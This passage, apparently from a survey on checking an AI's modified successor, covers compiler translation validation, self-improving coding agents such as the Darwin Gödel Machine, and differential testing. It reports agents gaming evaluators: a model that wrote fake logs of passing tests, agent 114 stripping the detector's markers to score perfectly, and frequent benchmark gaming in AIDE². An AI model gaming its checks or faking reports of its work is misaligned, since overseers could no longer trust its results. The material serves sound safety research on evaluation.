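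*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a validator of the same name for LLVM, a compiler framework with about 2.6 million lines of code. The validator needs no help from the compiler or its developers. It turns the code before and after an optimisation into one logical formula, and an automatic solver searches for an input that makes the new code do something the old code did not allow. Necula's validator raises an alarm whenever it can't complete a proof. To avoid false alarms, Alive2 reports a bug only when it finds a violation, and it follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions.

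Alive2's developers ran it on LLVM's test suite, which contains about 36,000 functions for testing this kind of optimisation. LLVM's own developers rarely see these tests fail, because each one compares the optimised code with a pattern written in advance as the expected result. Alive2 checks what the code does, so it is a much better test of correctness. It led to reports of 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by the time of publication. In one, LLVM had removed the addition of +0.0 from a floating-point calculation. Adding +0.0 turns −0.0 into +0.0, so removing it could change the result. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to the part of LLVM that generates code for ARM processors and found 46 more bugs.

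Lopes and colleagues also tested Alive2 on 36 publicly known bugs picked at random, and it detected 29. Five of the seven misses came from a simplification in how it represented memory, one from an infinite loop, and one from a loop that goes wrong only after about 65,000 repetitions. So Alive2 covers all inputs at once, but like an ordinary test, it can miss bugs that appear only after more loop repetitions than it checks. The work on Alive2 also uncovered six bugs in the underlying solver that could make the solver's answers wrong.

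Full applications were much harder to verify than short test functions. When Lopes and colleagues compiled the database program SQLite, optimisations changed about 12,200 functions. Alive2 proved 2,314 of these changes correct and found 38 violations. It ran out of time or memory on 2,202, and 7,543 involved features it did not support. An incumbent that adopted only changes Alive2 could prove correct would have refused about four in five, though nearly all of those were probably harmless.

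### From compilers to an AI's successor

The sorting change preserves behaviour, so it suits this approach. Necula's way of matching loops would not work on it, though, because bubble sort and merge sort go through quite different intermediate steps and no useful equation links their loops. The incumbent can instead prove that each routine returns the original entries in ascending order. A list of numbers has only one such ordering, so the outputs must be equal.

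If the routine sorts people by age, several results may be correct, because people of the same age can come in any order. Bubble sort normally leaves them in their original order. Merge sort does too if it takes from the left half when two entries tie, but a version that takes from the right half may swap them. If nothing in the system depends on the order of ties, a check for identical output would reject a correct change. A designer could relax the check to allow differences among ties, but another part of the system may have sorted the same people by name first and may rely on that order surviving. The designer therefore has to know whether anything depends on the order of ties before choosing the relation.

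Compiler researchers already use a relation weaker than equality. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of code in allowed ways. Alive2 therefore checks *refinement*, which holds if the old program was allowed to do everything the new program might do. The language definition determines what is allowed, and even LLVM's was not fully settled. Its reference manual was vague about how one instruction treats undefined values, and Lopes and colleagues found that different parts of the compiler used several of at least five possible readings. This caused wrong code in real programs, and the developers had to agree on a reading before anyone could fix the problem.

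An incumbent considering the planner change has no such manual. Its designers might require every plan to stay within a budget and delete nothing outside a working folder, but a planner that always returned an empty plan would pass. They would also need a measure of how good the plans are, which nobody can define exactly.

The choice of relation also affects what happens over many changes. If each successor behaves exactly as its predecessor did, the thousandth behaves exactly as the first did, just as CompCert's passes combine. Refinement also carries over from one change to the next. But if the relation has a tolerance, such as letting each successor score up to 1 per cent worse than the one before, the losses can build up over many changes even though every change passes its check.

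For the judge change, one relation that does carry over is that the new judge approves nothing the old judge would have refused. If the old judge never approves an unsafe successor, no later judge will either. But the judges can only become stricter, so the system could never adopt a judge that recognises good changes its predecessor could not assess. This resembles the descending series of theories, where each successor can justify less than the system that wrote it.

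Two versions of a program that reads its own code will receive different inputs in use, so they may behave differently even if they respond identically to identical inputs. None of the relations used by CompCert, Necula's validator and Alive2 covers running time, so the incumbent has to time a copy to find out whether the new sorting routine is faster.

### Neural networks

Most current AI systems store much of their ability in neural network weights, which have no matching loops or named variables to compare. Researchers on neural network equivalence therefore compare outputs. They choose a region of inputs and try to prove that, for every input in it, the two networks' outputs differ by at most a set amount, or that both networks rank the same answer first. A typical use is to check that a network still works after its weights are rounded to save memory.

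In many networks, each unit is active when its input is positive, passing that input on, and otherwise outputs zero. The network is a linear function for any fixed set of active units. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ such sets, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. The checkers instead calculate bounds on how much the two networks can differ at each layer, and split the input region into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose.

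In the early 2020s these tools typically handled networks of a few hundred to a few thousand units, including the 300-unit networks of an experimental system for avoiding aircraft collisions. Large language models are many orders of magnitude bigger. The method also works best when the second network is a slightly altered copy of the first, because the differences then stay small enough to bound. Retraining, however, usually changes all the weights and is meant to change some of the answers. Each bound also still allows some difference in output, and these differences can add up over successive changes.

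### Modifications that carry proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) deals with changes to programs that can modify themselves. Amin argues that such programs, including Eurisko, were ungovernable because nobody could check their changes in practice. Proof assistants and language models have now made checking practical. Under Amin's proposal, anyone or anything, including a language model, may propose a change but must attach evidence. A small trusted program called the *gate* admits the change only if the evidence meets a stated policy.

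Amin's main demonstration is a programming language in which a program can change the rules for running programs. One proposed change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) multiplies the numbers and yields 24. Ordinary expressions keep their values, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. The policy requires a *conservative extension*, which roughly means that whatever already worked must still work as before. The multiplication change comes with a proof of this in Lean, another proof assistant, so the gate admits it. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

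Conservative extension is a useful relation to require between an AI and its successor because it allows new abilities without anyone having to define a better result. A new planner could solve problems that the incumbent gives up on, as long as it returned the old plans for all the others. But it could not replace a poor plan with a better one, which is the main purpose of the planner change.

Amin also lets a program change the gate's policy if a second gate one level up approves. This would permit some changes to the judge, but the upper gate's policy would then have to be trusted. Amin lists the logic of repeated changes of this kind as an open question.

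### Cheaper proofs and the cost of specifications

Leroy needed years to write CompCert's proofs, and until recently that much work ruled out proof for nearly all software. Language models have changed this. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that they are especially well suited to writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

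The gains extend to translation validation. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, a tool in which a language model writes the difficult parts of each proof and Lean checks the result. Trivet handles loops by induction, as in the example of g × i + 3, so its proofs hold for any number of repetitions. The model supplies the linking equation. On a test set of 148 proposed LLVM transformations, half of them wrong, Trivet proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the others. One correct transformation replaces the test "(x ÷ y) × y ≤ x", where ÷ is whole-number division, with "true". Alive2 failed to settle the 32-bit version in two hours, while Trivet took under six minutes. So far Trivet handles only whole-number operations and loops of one simple form that the new version of the code removes.

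Kim and colleagues checked language-model translations of 519 small C programs into Rust. Their system proved 486 translations correct for all executions, found three that were wrong, and left 30 undecided. Each check took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, so an incumbent could reasonably require a proof for every routine change of this size.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. The proofs come to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). OpenNET's Russian-language *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes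 and that along the way Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

The specifications for those libraries were unusually easy to obtain because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random input and check for crashes. The project converted these tests into formal statements that no input causes a crash, a property that means much the same for any program. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard, but there too the specification already existed. Kim and colleagues had to specify how data in C corresponds to data in Rust before the model could prove anything about a translation. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that verifies software, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

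A language model could also draft the specification, but then the system proposing a change would set the standard for judging it. Liao and colleagues guard against a simple form of this problem. Trivet accepts a proof only if the model has not changed the theorem or either version of the program, has added no axioms, and has left no gaps in the proof. Otherwise, a model that could not prove the theorem might replace it with an easier one, and Lean would correctly confirm the proof of the easier theorem.

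## Systems that test modified copies of themselves and keep the best

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the Gödel machine's proof that a change is an improvement with a trial on programming tasks. Such a proof would need an exact definition of what makes one coding agent better than another, and nobody has written one. They also doubt that anyone could predict a change's effect by reasoning alone, since a new tool for running tests may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

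### The Darwin Gödel Machine as an algorithm

Each agent in this system is a body of Python code around a language model. The code determines what the model sees and which tools it can use. The first agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The machine keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only this one, and repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
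2. Choose something to improve. Typically the machine draws a task that the parent failed, and a separate language model reads the record of the attempt and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
3. Have the parent make this change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the copy on 10 tasks. If it does well enough, test it on about 50 more. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, the strongest copies go on to a total of 200.
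5. Add the copy to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) gives the weight for step 1 as σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where s is the share of tasks the agent solves, c is its number of children, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is always above zero, so every agent has some chance of becoming a parent. If neither has children, an agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine children and the weaker one still has none, their chances are about equal.

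Step 5 sets a low bar for entering the archive, and a copy can qualify even if it scores worse than its parent. This proved useful because the best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, and an incumbent that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Keeping a poor copy to build on later is a much smaller commitment than making it the successor, provided it stays in the sandbox, though an archive may also preserve unsafe versions.

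The machine cannot change the language model, the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive, or the benchmark that scores the copies. It therefore repeatedly makes something like the planner change, but never the judge change. It also relies on an assumption, stated by Zhang and colleagues, that an agent that solves more coding tasks will be better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task.

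The machine ran for 80 iterations on each benchmark, making one new agent each time. On SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real problems in open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A 2026 successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, has since reached 71.7 per cent on Polyglot using a newer language model.

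Comparisons between versions of the machine are still informative. In one version, the original agent edited all its descendants, so improved agents never edited anything. Progress soon slowed, and the best SWE-bench score was 39 per cent. Another version had no archive and always modified its latest working agent. It never got beyond about 23 per cent, because a bad change became the starting point for everything after it.

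The Polyglot figures also show why the winning score may be too high. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent of the whole benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks were no easier for it. A system that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent that was partly lucky, which probably explains some of the gap. But the improvement was not all luck, because the agent that the machine had developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, twice the original agent's share, without any selection on those tasks.

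### Where the improvement comes from

Using the machine's public logs, He tested whether the agent studies a failure, works out the cause and removes it, and found no evidence that it does. The machine usually draws the failed task at random, so a change that responds to that failure should repair it more often than it repairs the parent's other failures. Of 145 changes, 12 repaired the chosen task, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice made no difference. The test had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points.

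The changes may still have been useful, since one that helps with all failures equally would look the same in this test. But the average benefit was small, as a typical change on SWE-bench repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. He then simulated the search with changes that, on average, neither helped nor harmed. Selection alone produced a median best score of 51 per cent, close to the real machine's 50. He had taken the simulation's settings from the same runs, so the match shows only that selection could be enough to explain the real score.

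When agents edited themselves, 49 per cent of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working copy, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75 and 23 per cent. But he found no sign that better agents made better changes. The assumption that better coding means better self-modification therefore has some support, but mainly in the sense that better coders break their copies less often.

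In a separate experiment, He gave a small language model one question it had got wrong, along with the right answer, and asked it to revise its own instructions. Of 27 working revisions, 14 fixed that answer, but only four raised the model's score on the full set of 180 questions. On average, the revisions corrected 28 per cent of its 37 wrong answers and broke 31 per cent of its 143 right ones. Many of the right answers broke because the model had rewritten a line that controlled their length and format. A tester who reran only the failed question would have approved about half of the revisions, and most of those were harmful.

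If changes to a system are nearly as likely to harm it as to help, improvement depends mostly on how well the evaluator tells good changes from bad ones, and an error in the evaluator can do a lot of damage.

### The agent that removed the markers

On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without calling the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the model wrote a log of unit tests passing when it had never run them. The false log then became part of the model's input, and the model continued as though its code had passed.

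Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault in itself. They added markers to the agent's log whenever a tool actually ran. A model imitating a tool call would tend to imitate the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a false claim. On each task, a copy could earn up to one point for a log without false claims. It could earn up to another point for using tools every time it called the model, but only if the log had no false claims. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it was modifying itself and told it not to change the markers.

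In 150 iterations the machine produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and made real progress. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, one of which replaced the markers in the log with a different format. The model could still make false claims, but the detector no longer had any markers to find. This kind of gaming happened more often when the researchers left the checking functions visible.

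Agent 114 had not altered the checking functions, which worked as written, but they relied on output from logging code that the agent could edit. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the agent's change in the archive, which records every modification. The problem was not visible in the score, and keeping the highest-scoring agent would have meant choosing agent 114 over agent 96.

Selection makes a flawed evaluator much more dangerous than it would be in a single test. Suppose one change in a hundred happens to fool the evaluator into giving a perfect score. If the incumbent tests one copy, the chance of being fooled is 1 per cent. If it tests 150 and keeps the best, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one fools the evaluator, and that copy will be at or near the top. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because selecting for high scores favours changes that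 exploit the evaluator's faults as well as real improvements.

### What the later systems changed

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. Their machine therefore decides which agent to modify next by pooling each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent is tested on 60 tasks. A solves 30 and its children solve 15 each, while B solves 24 and its children solve 30 and 36. A has a better score than B, but A's family has solved a third of its tasks and B's family half, so the machine would favour B. It chooses partly at random, so that families with few results still get a chance.

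Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a machine with access to the true value of this pooled measure could do what the Gödel machine does. A real machine can only estimate that value by building and testing descendants. This is a problem for a system deciding whether to hand over to a successor, because the best evidence of how well the successor will make later changes comes from letting a copy of it make some.

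Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. They point out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't also get better at editing its own code, so the old assumption that the two skills improve together is likely to fail outside programming. They ran their system on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved the resulting agents to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, keeping the procedure that proposes changes fixed for 50 iterations. The best agents this produced graded a median of 63 per cent of solutions correctly. When the researchers started from the original, untrained system, the median was zero, partly because its agents did not give their answers in the required form. When they transferred only the procedure that proposes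 changes, the median was 62 per cent.

A useful way to test a change to the part of a system that makes changes is to give a modified copy a fixed number of attempts at improving something and measure the best result. This does not test the part that judges the copies. In the main experiments, the agents could not alter how the system scored them or chose which ones to use as parents for new copies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that keeping these parts fixed makes the experiments more stable and safer.

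AIDE², a system for improving AI research agents, uses two sets of scores to make gaming harder. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give each modified agent a set of research tasks with public scores to use as it works. When the agent has finished, the system grades its chosen solutions on data the agent has not seen. A modified agent replaces the current one only if this hidden grade is the highest so far. In eight days the system accepted seven of 99 proposed changes, and the hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent also matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

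Srikanth and colleagues then measured gaming directly. They asked agents to speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code, scored each piece in isolation, and then put it into a real training program to see whether the speedup remained. The original agent gamed the isolated score in 55 per cent of cases, the final agent in 32 per cent, and the engineers' agent in 39 per cent. The drop from the original agent to the final one is encouraging because nobody had selected for less gaming, but 32 per cent is still high. The final agent contained instructions to prefer solutions that would hold up on unseen data, but the researchers could not tell which changes had reduced the gaming.

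One of the accepted changes fixed the evaluation itself. A scoring script crashed on all its test cases if any one of them failed, and the agent added a small patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the system repaired the evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the incident also shows that the agent's code could affect how its work was scored, so such an agent might also be able to damage a scorer.

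Hidden grades are noisy too. A change that gets a lucky grade becomes the basis for all later changes. The Statistical Gödel Machine addresses this problem by requiring stronger evidence for each change. AIDE² also did not show that its improved agents were better at running the improvement process. In the main run, the engineers' agent proposed all the changes. When the researchers gave that job to an agent from halfway through the run, three trials ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The trials varied too much to say which agent was better.

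### Letting the evaluator change

A fixed evaluator also limits how far a system can improve, because progress slows or stops once the agents have learned everything the evaluator can distinguish (University of Cambridge, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, 2026). *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets evaluators improve alongside the agents they score. These evaluators are AI agents that review code, papers or mathematical proofs.

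The search runs in periods, and in each one a single frozen evaluator scores all the agents while rival evaluators develop in parallel. At the end of each period, the system tests the evaluators on held-out cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. A rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on these cases. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because the old and new scores do not measure the same thing.

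On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. In the work on papers, a reviewer that had developed without evaluator changes was biased towards AI-written papers, accepting them 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates. It judged about 80 per cent of the known cases correctly, somewhat fewer than the lenient reviewer.

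This is the closest any of these systems comes to the judge change, and it follows Shah's advice to test such a change before adopting it. The guarantee depends on how accurately the system measures each evaluator. If every measured score is within one percentage point of the true score, a new evaluator can be at most two points worse than the old one. If the system takes new measurements for each replacement, these losses could add up over many replacements.

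### What a protected evaluator forbids

The system under change must not be able to edit its evaluator, as Eurisko's H59 shows, or bypass it, as agent 114 shows. Gaming increased when the checking functions were visible, which is a reason to stop the system reading the evaluator too. Designers could meet all three conditions by running the evaluator outside the sandbox and having it collect its own evidence. In the tool-use experiment, the sandbox could have recorded each command it carried out, and the evaluator could have compared that record with the model's claims. Removing the markers from the agent's log would then have achieved nothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest.

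Even this protection has limits. An agent can exploit an evaluator that measures the wrong thing without tampering with it, as Eurisko did with its overcrewed warships. Hidden tests can also lose some of their value with repeated use. In AIDE², the agent that proposed changes saw the hidden grade of every earlier version, so the search as a whole could still adapt to those grades. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues similarly say that their held-out tasks prevent agents from seeing the final test but do not stop them gaming the scores used in training.

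The scores in these systems do not establish any safety property, because they are averages over a limited set of tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make a system less safe while its scores rise.

Protecting code also prevents the system from improving it, as with Eurisko's meta-level. If its evaluator had been fully protected, AIDE² could not have fixed its scoring script, and a person would have had to notice the fault. A system with a fully protected evaluator also cannot adopt a better judge of proposed changes, however clear the evidence for it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine relaxes this restriction by protecting the known answers, the replacement rule and the scoring code while allowing the evaluators to change. This works where people have already decided which papers or patches were good. For a judge of successors,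 the known answers would have to include changes that looked good at first but caused harm several versions later, and nobody has a collection of such changes.

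## Comparing the old and new versions on the same inputs

The systems in the previous section mostly had answers to score against, such as tests that a patch had to pass or reviewers' past decisions to accept or reject papers. Where no such answers exist, the incumbent can still use *differential testing*, which means giving itself and a modified copy the same input and comparing what they do. A difference doesn't show which version is right, and the method misses any fault that both versions share.

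### Looking for differences instead of right answers

A computer can run a million tests overnight, but someone or something must then decide whether each result is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this the oracle problem in their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, and McKeeman called it the ugliest problem in testing in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). McKeeman was testing C compilers at the computer manufacturer Digital with randomly generated programs. To work out what such a program should print, a person would have to trace every step the computer takes. Only crashes were easy to judge, because a crash is never the right answer.

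McKeeman got around this by giving each program to several compilers that are all supposed to follow the same C standard. If one produced a different result, there was probably a bug somewhere, and a person could look into it. Most tests produced no difference, so nobody had to check them.

The test programs had to be well formed enough to reach the compiler's later stages. Random characters rarely got past the stage that splits the text into words, although one long line crashed a compiler. Programs with correct syntax got further, and one compiler rejected the legal expression 1==1==1. Programs that also followed the rules about types and declarations mostly compiled and ran, but many stopped when they divided by zero. McKeeman eventually started from partly written programs, so that the results resembled real code and printed enough output to reveal differences. An incumbent testing a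 new planner faces a similar problem, since random text in place of a task would mostly test the planner's error messages.

Testers tend to forget that settings are inputs too. In the first test with randomly generated settings, a compiler could not compile its own header files.

Two compilers can produce different results from the same program and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. Someone still has to investigate these differences, which is a lot of work even if they occur in only a small share of millions of tests.

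### Csmith and the compilers

The answer in Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, was to generate only programs with a single correct meaning. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a program may do anything at all, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose. Their generator, Csmith, avoids the first kind and makes sure that the output never depends on the second. It builds a program piece by piece:

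1. It picks the next construct at random, such as an assignment, a loop or a function call, and picks again if the rules of C forbid that construct at this point.
2. If the construct needs a variable or a function, Csmith chooses an existing one or creates a new one.
3. It works out which variables each pointer could now refer to, and which variables the new code reads and writes.
4. It checks that the new code is safe. If not, it throws the code away and tries again.

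Loops complicate this because a line that writes through a pointer may be safe when Csmith generates it, but will fail on the second pass if a later line in the loop sets that pointer to null. Csmith therefore checks the whole loop once it is complete, and deletes code from the end until the loop is safe. Other dangers are easier to handle while the program runs, so Csmith wraps arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow and forces array indexes into range.

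Each finished program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The testers compile the program with several compilers and compare the checksums. If two differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which.

In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC, the GNU C compiler, and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, meaning they were serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, for example, produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255 when the two numbers had different types.

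The most common cause was a fault in the safety check an optimiser runs before it changes the code. LLVM could simplify "x = 0 or x < c" to "x < c" whenever c is above zero, because the second condition then includes the first. But the check treated −3 as a huge positive number, so LLVM also simplified "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", which is wrong when x is 0.

These compilers had already passed large test suites. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the compilers' code those suites ran, then added 10,000 random programs. The additional programs raised the share of GCC's lines that ran by less than half a percentage point, and the share of LLVM's C compiler by even less. The suites had already run most of the lines that the random programs ran, but not with the unusual combinations of features that made the compilers fail. A high percentage of lines run is therefore weak evidence that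 testing was thorough.

Newer versions were sometimes worse than older ones. LLVM 2.2 miscompiled 0.17 per cent of the random programs, LLVM 2.4 miscompiled 7.5 per cent, and LLVM 2.8 miscompiled 0.0002 per cent.

Csmith also found faults in CompCert, despite its proof. Six were in the front end, the part that first reads the C program, which the proof did not cover at the time. In one, CompCert 1.6 compared −1 with the result of a logical operation and returned 0 instead of 1. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Two other faults arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on an instruction field, so CompCert could put too large a number there. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject such a number, and it did. Csmith also found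 a handful of crashes.

The testers then used about six years of processor time on the version under development in early 2011 and found no case where it produced wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no such errors, and it lacked the optimiser bugs they had found in all the others.

Six years without a failure can't exclude a very rare one. But the result is strong evidence for the value of proof, because the same tests found bugs in every compiler that lacked one. It is also good evidence for the value of testing, which found mistakes in the unproved code and in an assumption behind the proof, so an AI system that has proved a change safe still has good reason to run the modified copy.

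### Pairing the incumbent with a modified copy

The compilers Csmith tested came from different teams, whereas the incumbent and its copy are two versions of one program. Comparing versions is also common in ordinary software. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes the practice at Google, where tens of thousands of engineers work on billions of lines of shared code.

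The comparison is informative only if the change is the only difference between the two runs. Giving both versions the same single stream of random numbers can still introduce other differences. Suppose the incumbent draws one number to choose a route and the next to choose a departure time, while the copy draws two for the route. Every later choice then uses a different number in the two versions, and the outputs may differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the new planner. Using a separate stream for each purpose avoids this.

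A language model can give different answers to the same question even with its randomness set to zero, when it should always choose the most probable next word. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one model the same question a thousand times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of some additions, which changes the rounding. Rewriting the relevant operations to work the same way for any batch size made all thousand answers identical, but slowed the model somewhat. An easier precaution is to compare the incumbent with itself on the same inputs first. Any differences are noise, and the copy has to differ from the incumbent by more than that before anyone draws a conclusion.

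A mistake in the set-up can also look like a difference between versions. OpenAI (2026) revised its published figures for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had run the earlier evaluation with the wrong configuration.

Long tasks are harder to compare because once the copy takes an action that the incumbent would not have taken, the two face different situations. The tester can replay a recording of the incumbent's work, stop at each step and check what the copy would do next. This gives both versions the same input at each step, but it doesn't test how the copy handles situations created by its own actions. So the tester should also let the copy finish some tasks by itself and compare only the results.

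The incumbent should write down which differences it expects before it looks at any, since almost any difference is easy to explain afterwards. For the sorting change, only the running time should differ. The planner change is meant to produce different plans, but it shouldn't alter how the system sorts lists, answers questions or asks for permission to delete a file. Differences in those behaviors are unintended, and the incumbent can investigate them without knowing what makes a good plan.

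Testers can also check whether a planner's answers to related questions fit together. Increasing only the planner's budget should not make its best plan worse by the planner's own measure. Renaming the towns on the map should change only the names in the route. This method, called *metamorphic testing*, compares answers to related questions, so it can expose a fault even when the incumbent shares it.

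Where right answers do exist, pairing shows something that total scores hide. Suppose both versions attempt the same 1,000 tasks:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | 760 | 40 |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 70 | 130 |

The incumbent solves 800 tasks and the copy solves 830, an apparent gain of 30, but the copy also fails 40 tasks that the incumbent solved. The trade may be a good one if those 40 are scattered at random, but probably not if they are all requests that the incumbent correctly refused. These 40 failures deserve the closest reading. They are also easier to diagnose than the 130 tasks that both versions get wrong, because each can be compared with the incumbent's correct run.

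SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of whether OpenAI's model would help with biological misuse. One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading screening. The testers switched off the separate filters that normally surround the model. Earlier pre-release models had refused such requests under these conditions, but an early variant of the new model rarely did. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. With the filters on, all variants had always refused, so a test of the complete product would have missed the change. The model's scores on the biology benchmarks were mixed compared with earlier models and did not stand out. The testers noticed the problem because they had kept the old test and its results.

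Comparing outputs can reveal a difference between two versions only on inputs where their outputs differ, and there may be very few of these. *Differential program analysis* searches for such inputs, partly by examining the code. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that no method can always find them. With neural networks, researchers can sometimes compare internal activity instead. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared language models' internal activity before and after extra training on a narrow subject, using the first few words of unrelated text. The difference revealed what the extra training had been about. When the researchers added it back into a model's activity, the model wrote text that resembled the training material. The trace largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text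 into the training, so its absence doesn't show that a copy is unchanged.

### Faults that both versions share

If both versions make the same mistake, their outputs agree and the test passes. This is a bigger problem for an AI than for Csmith, since a modified copy shares nearly all of its code or weights with the incumbent. If both use the routine that finds the middle of a list by adding two positions, both will fail on the same very long lists. Differential testing can reveal faults that the change introduced, but it provides almost no evidence about faults that were already there.

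One remedy is to bring in a separately built system. This worked well for compilers. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output from one of Csmith's programs. They suspect this is because most bugs are in the optimisers, which work on an internal form of the program that differs a lot between compilers.

Separate construction does not always help so much. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification, each to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. If they had failed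 independently, two or more would have failed together on about 130 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made similar mistakes there, without copying from one another. Several, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds the cosines.

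Language models have much more in common than those students did, since they learn from overlapping text and often from one another's output. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, far more often than if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

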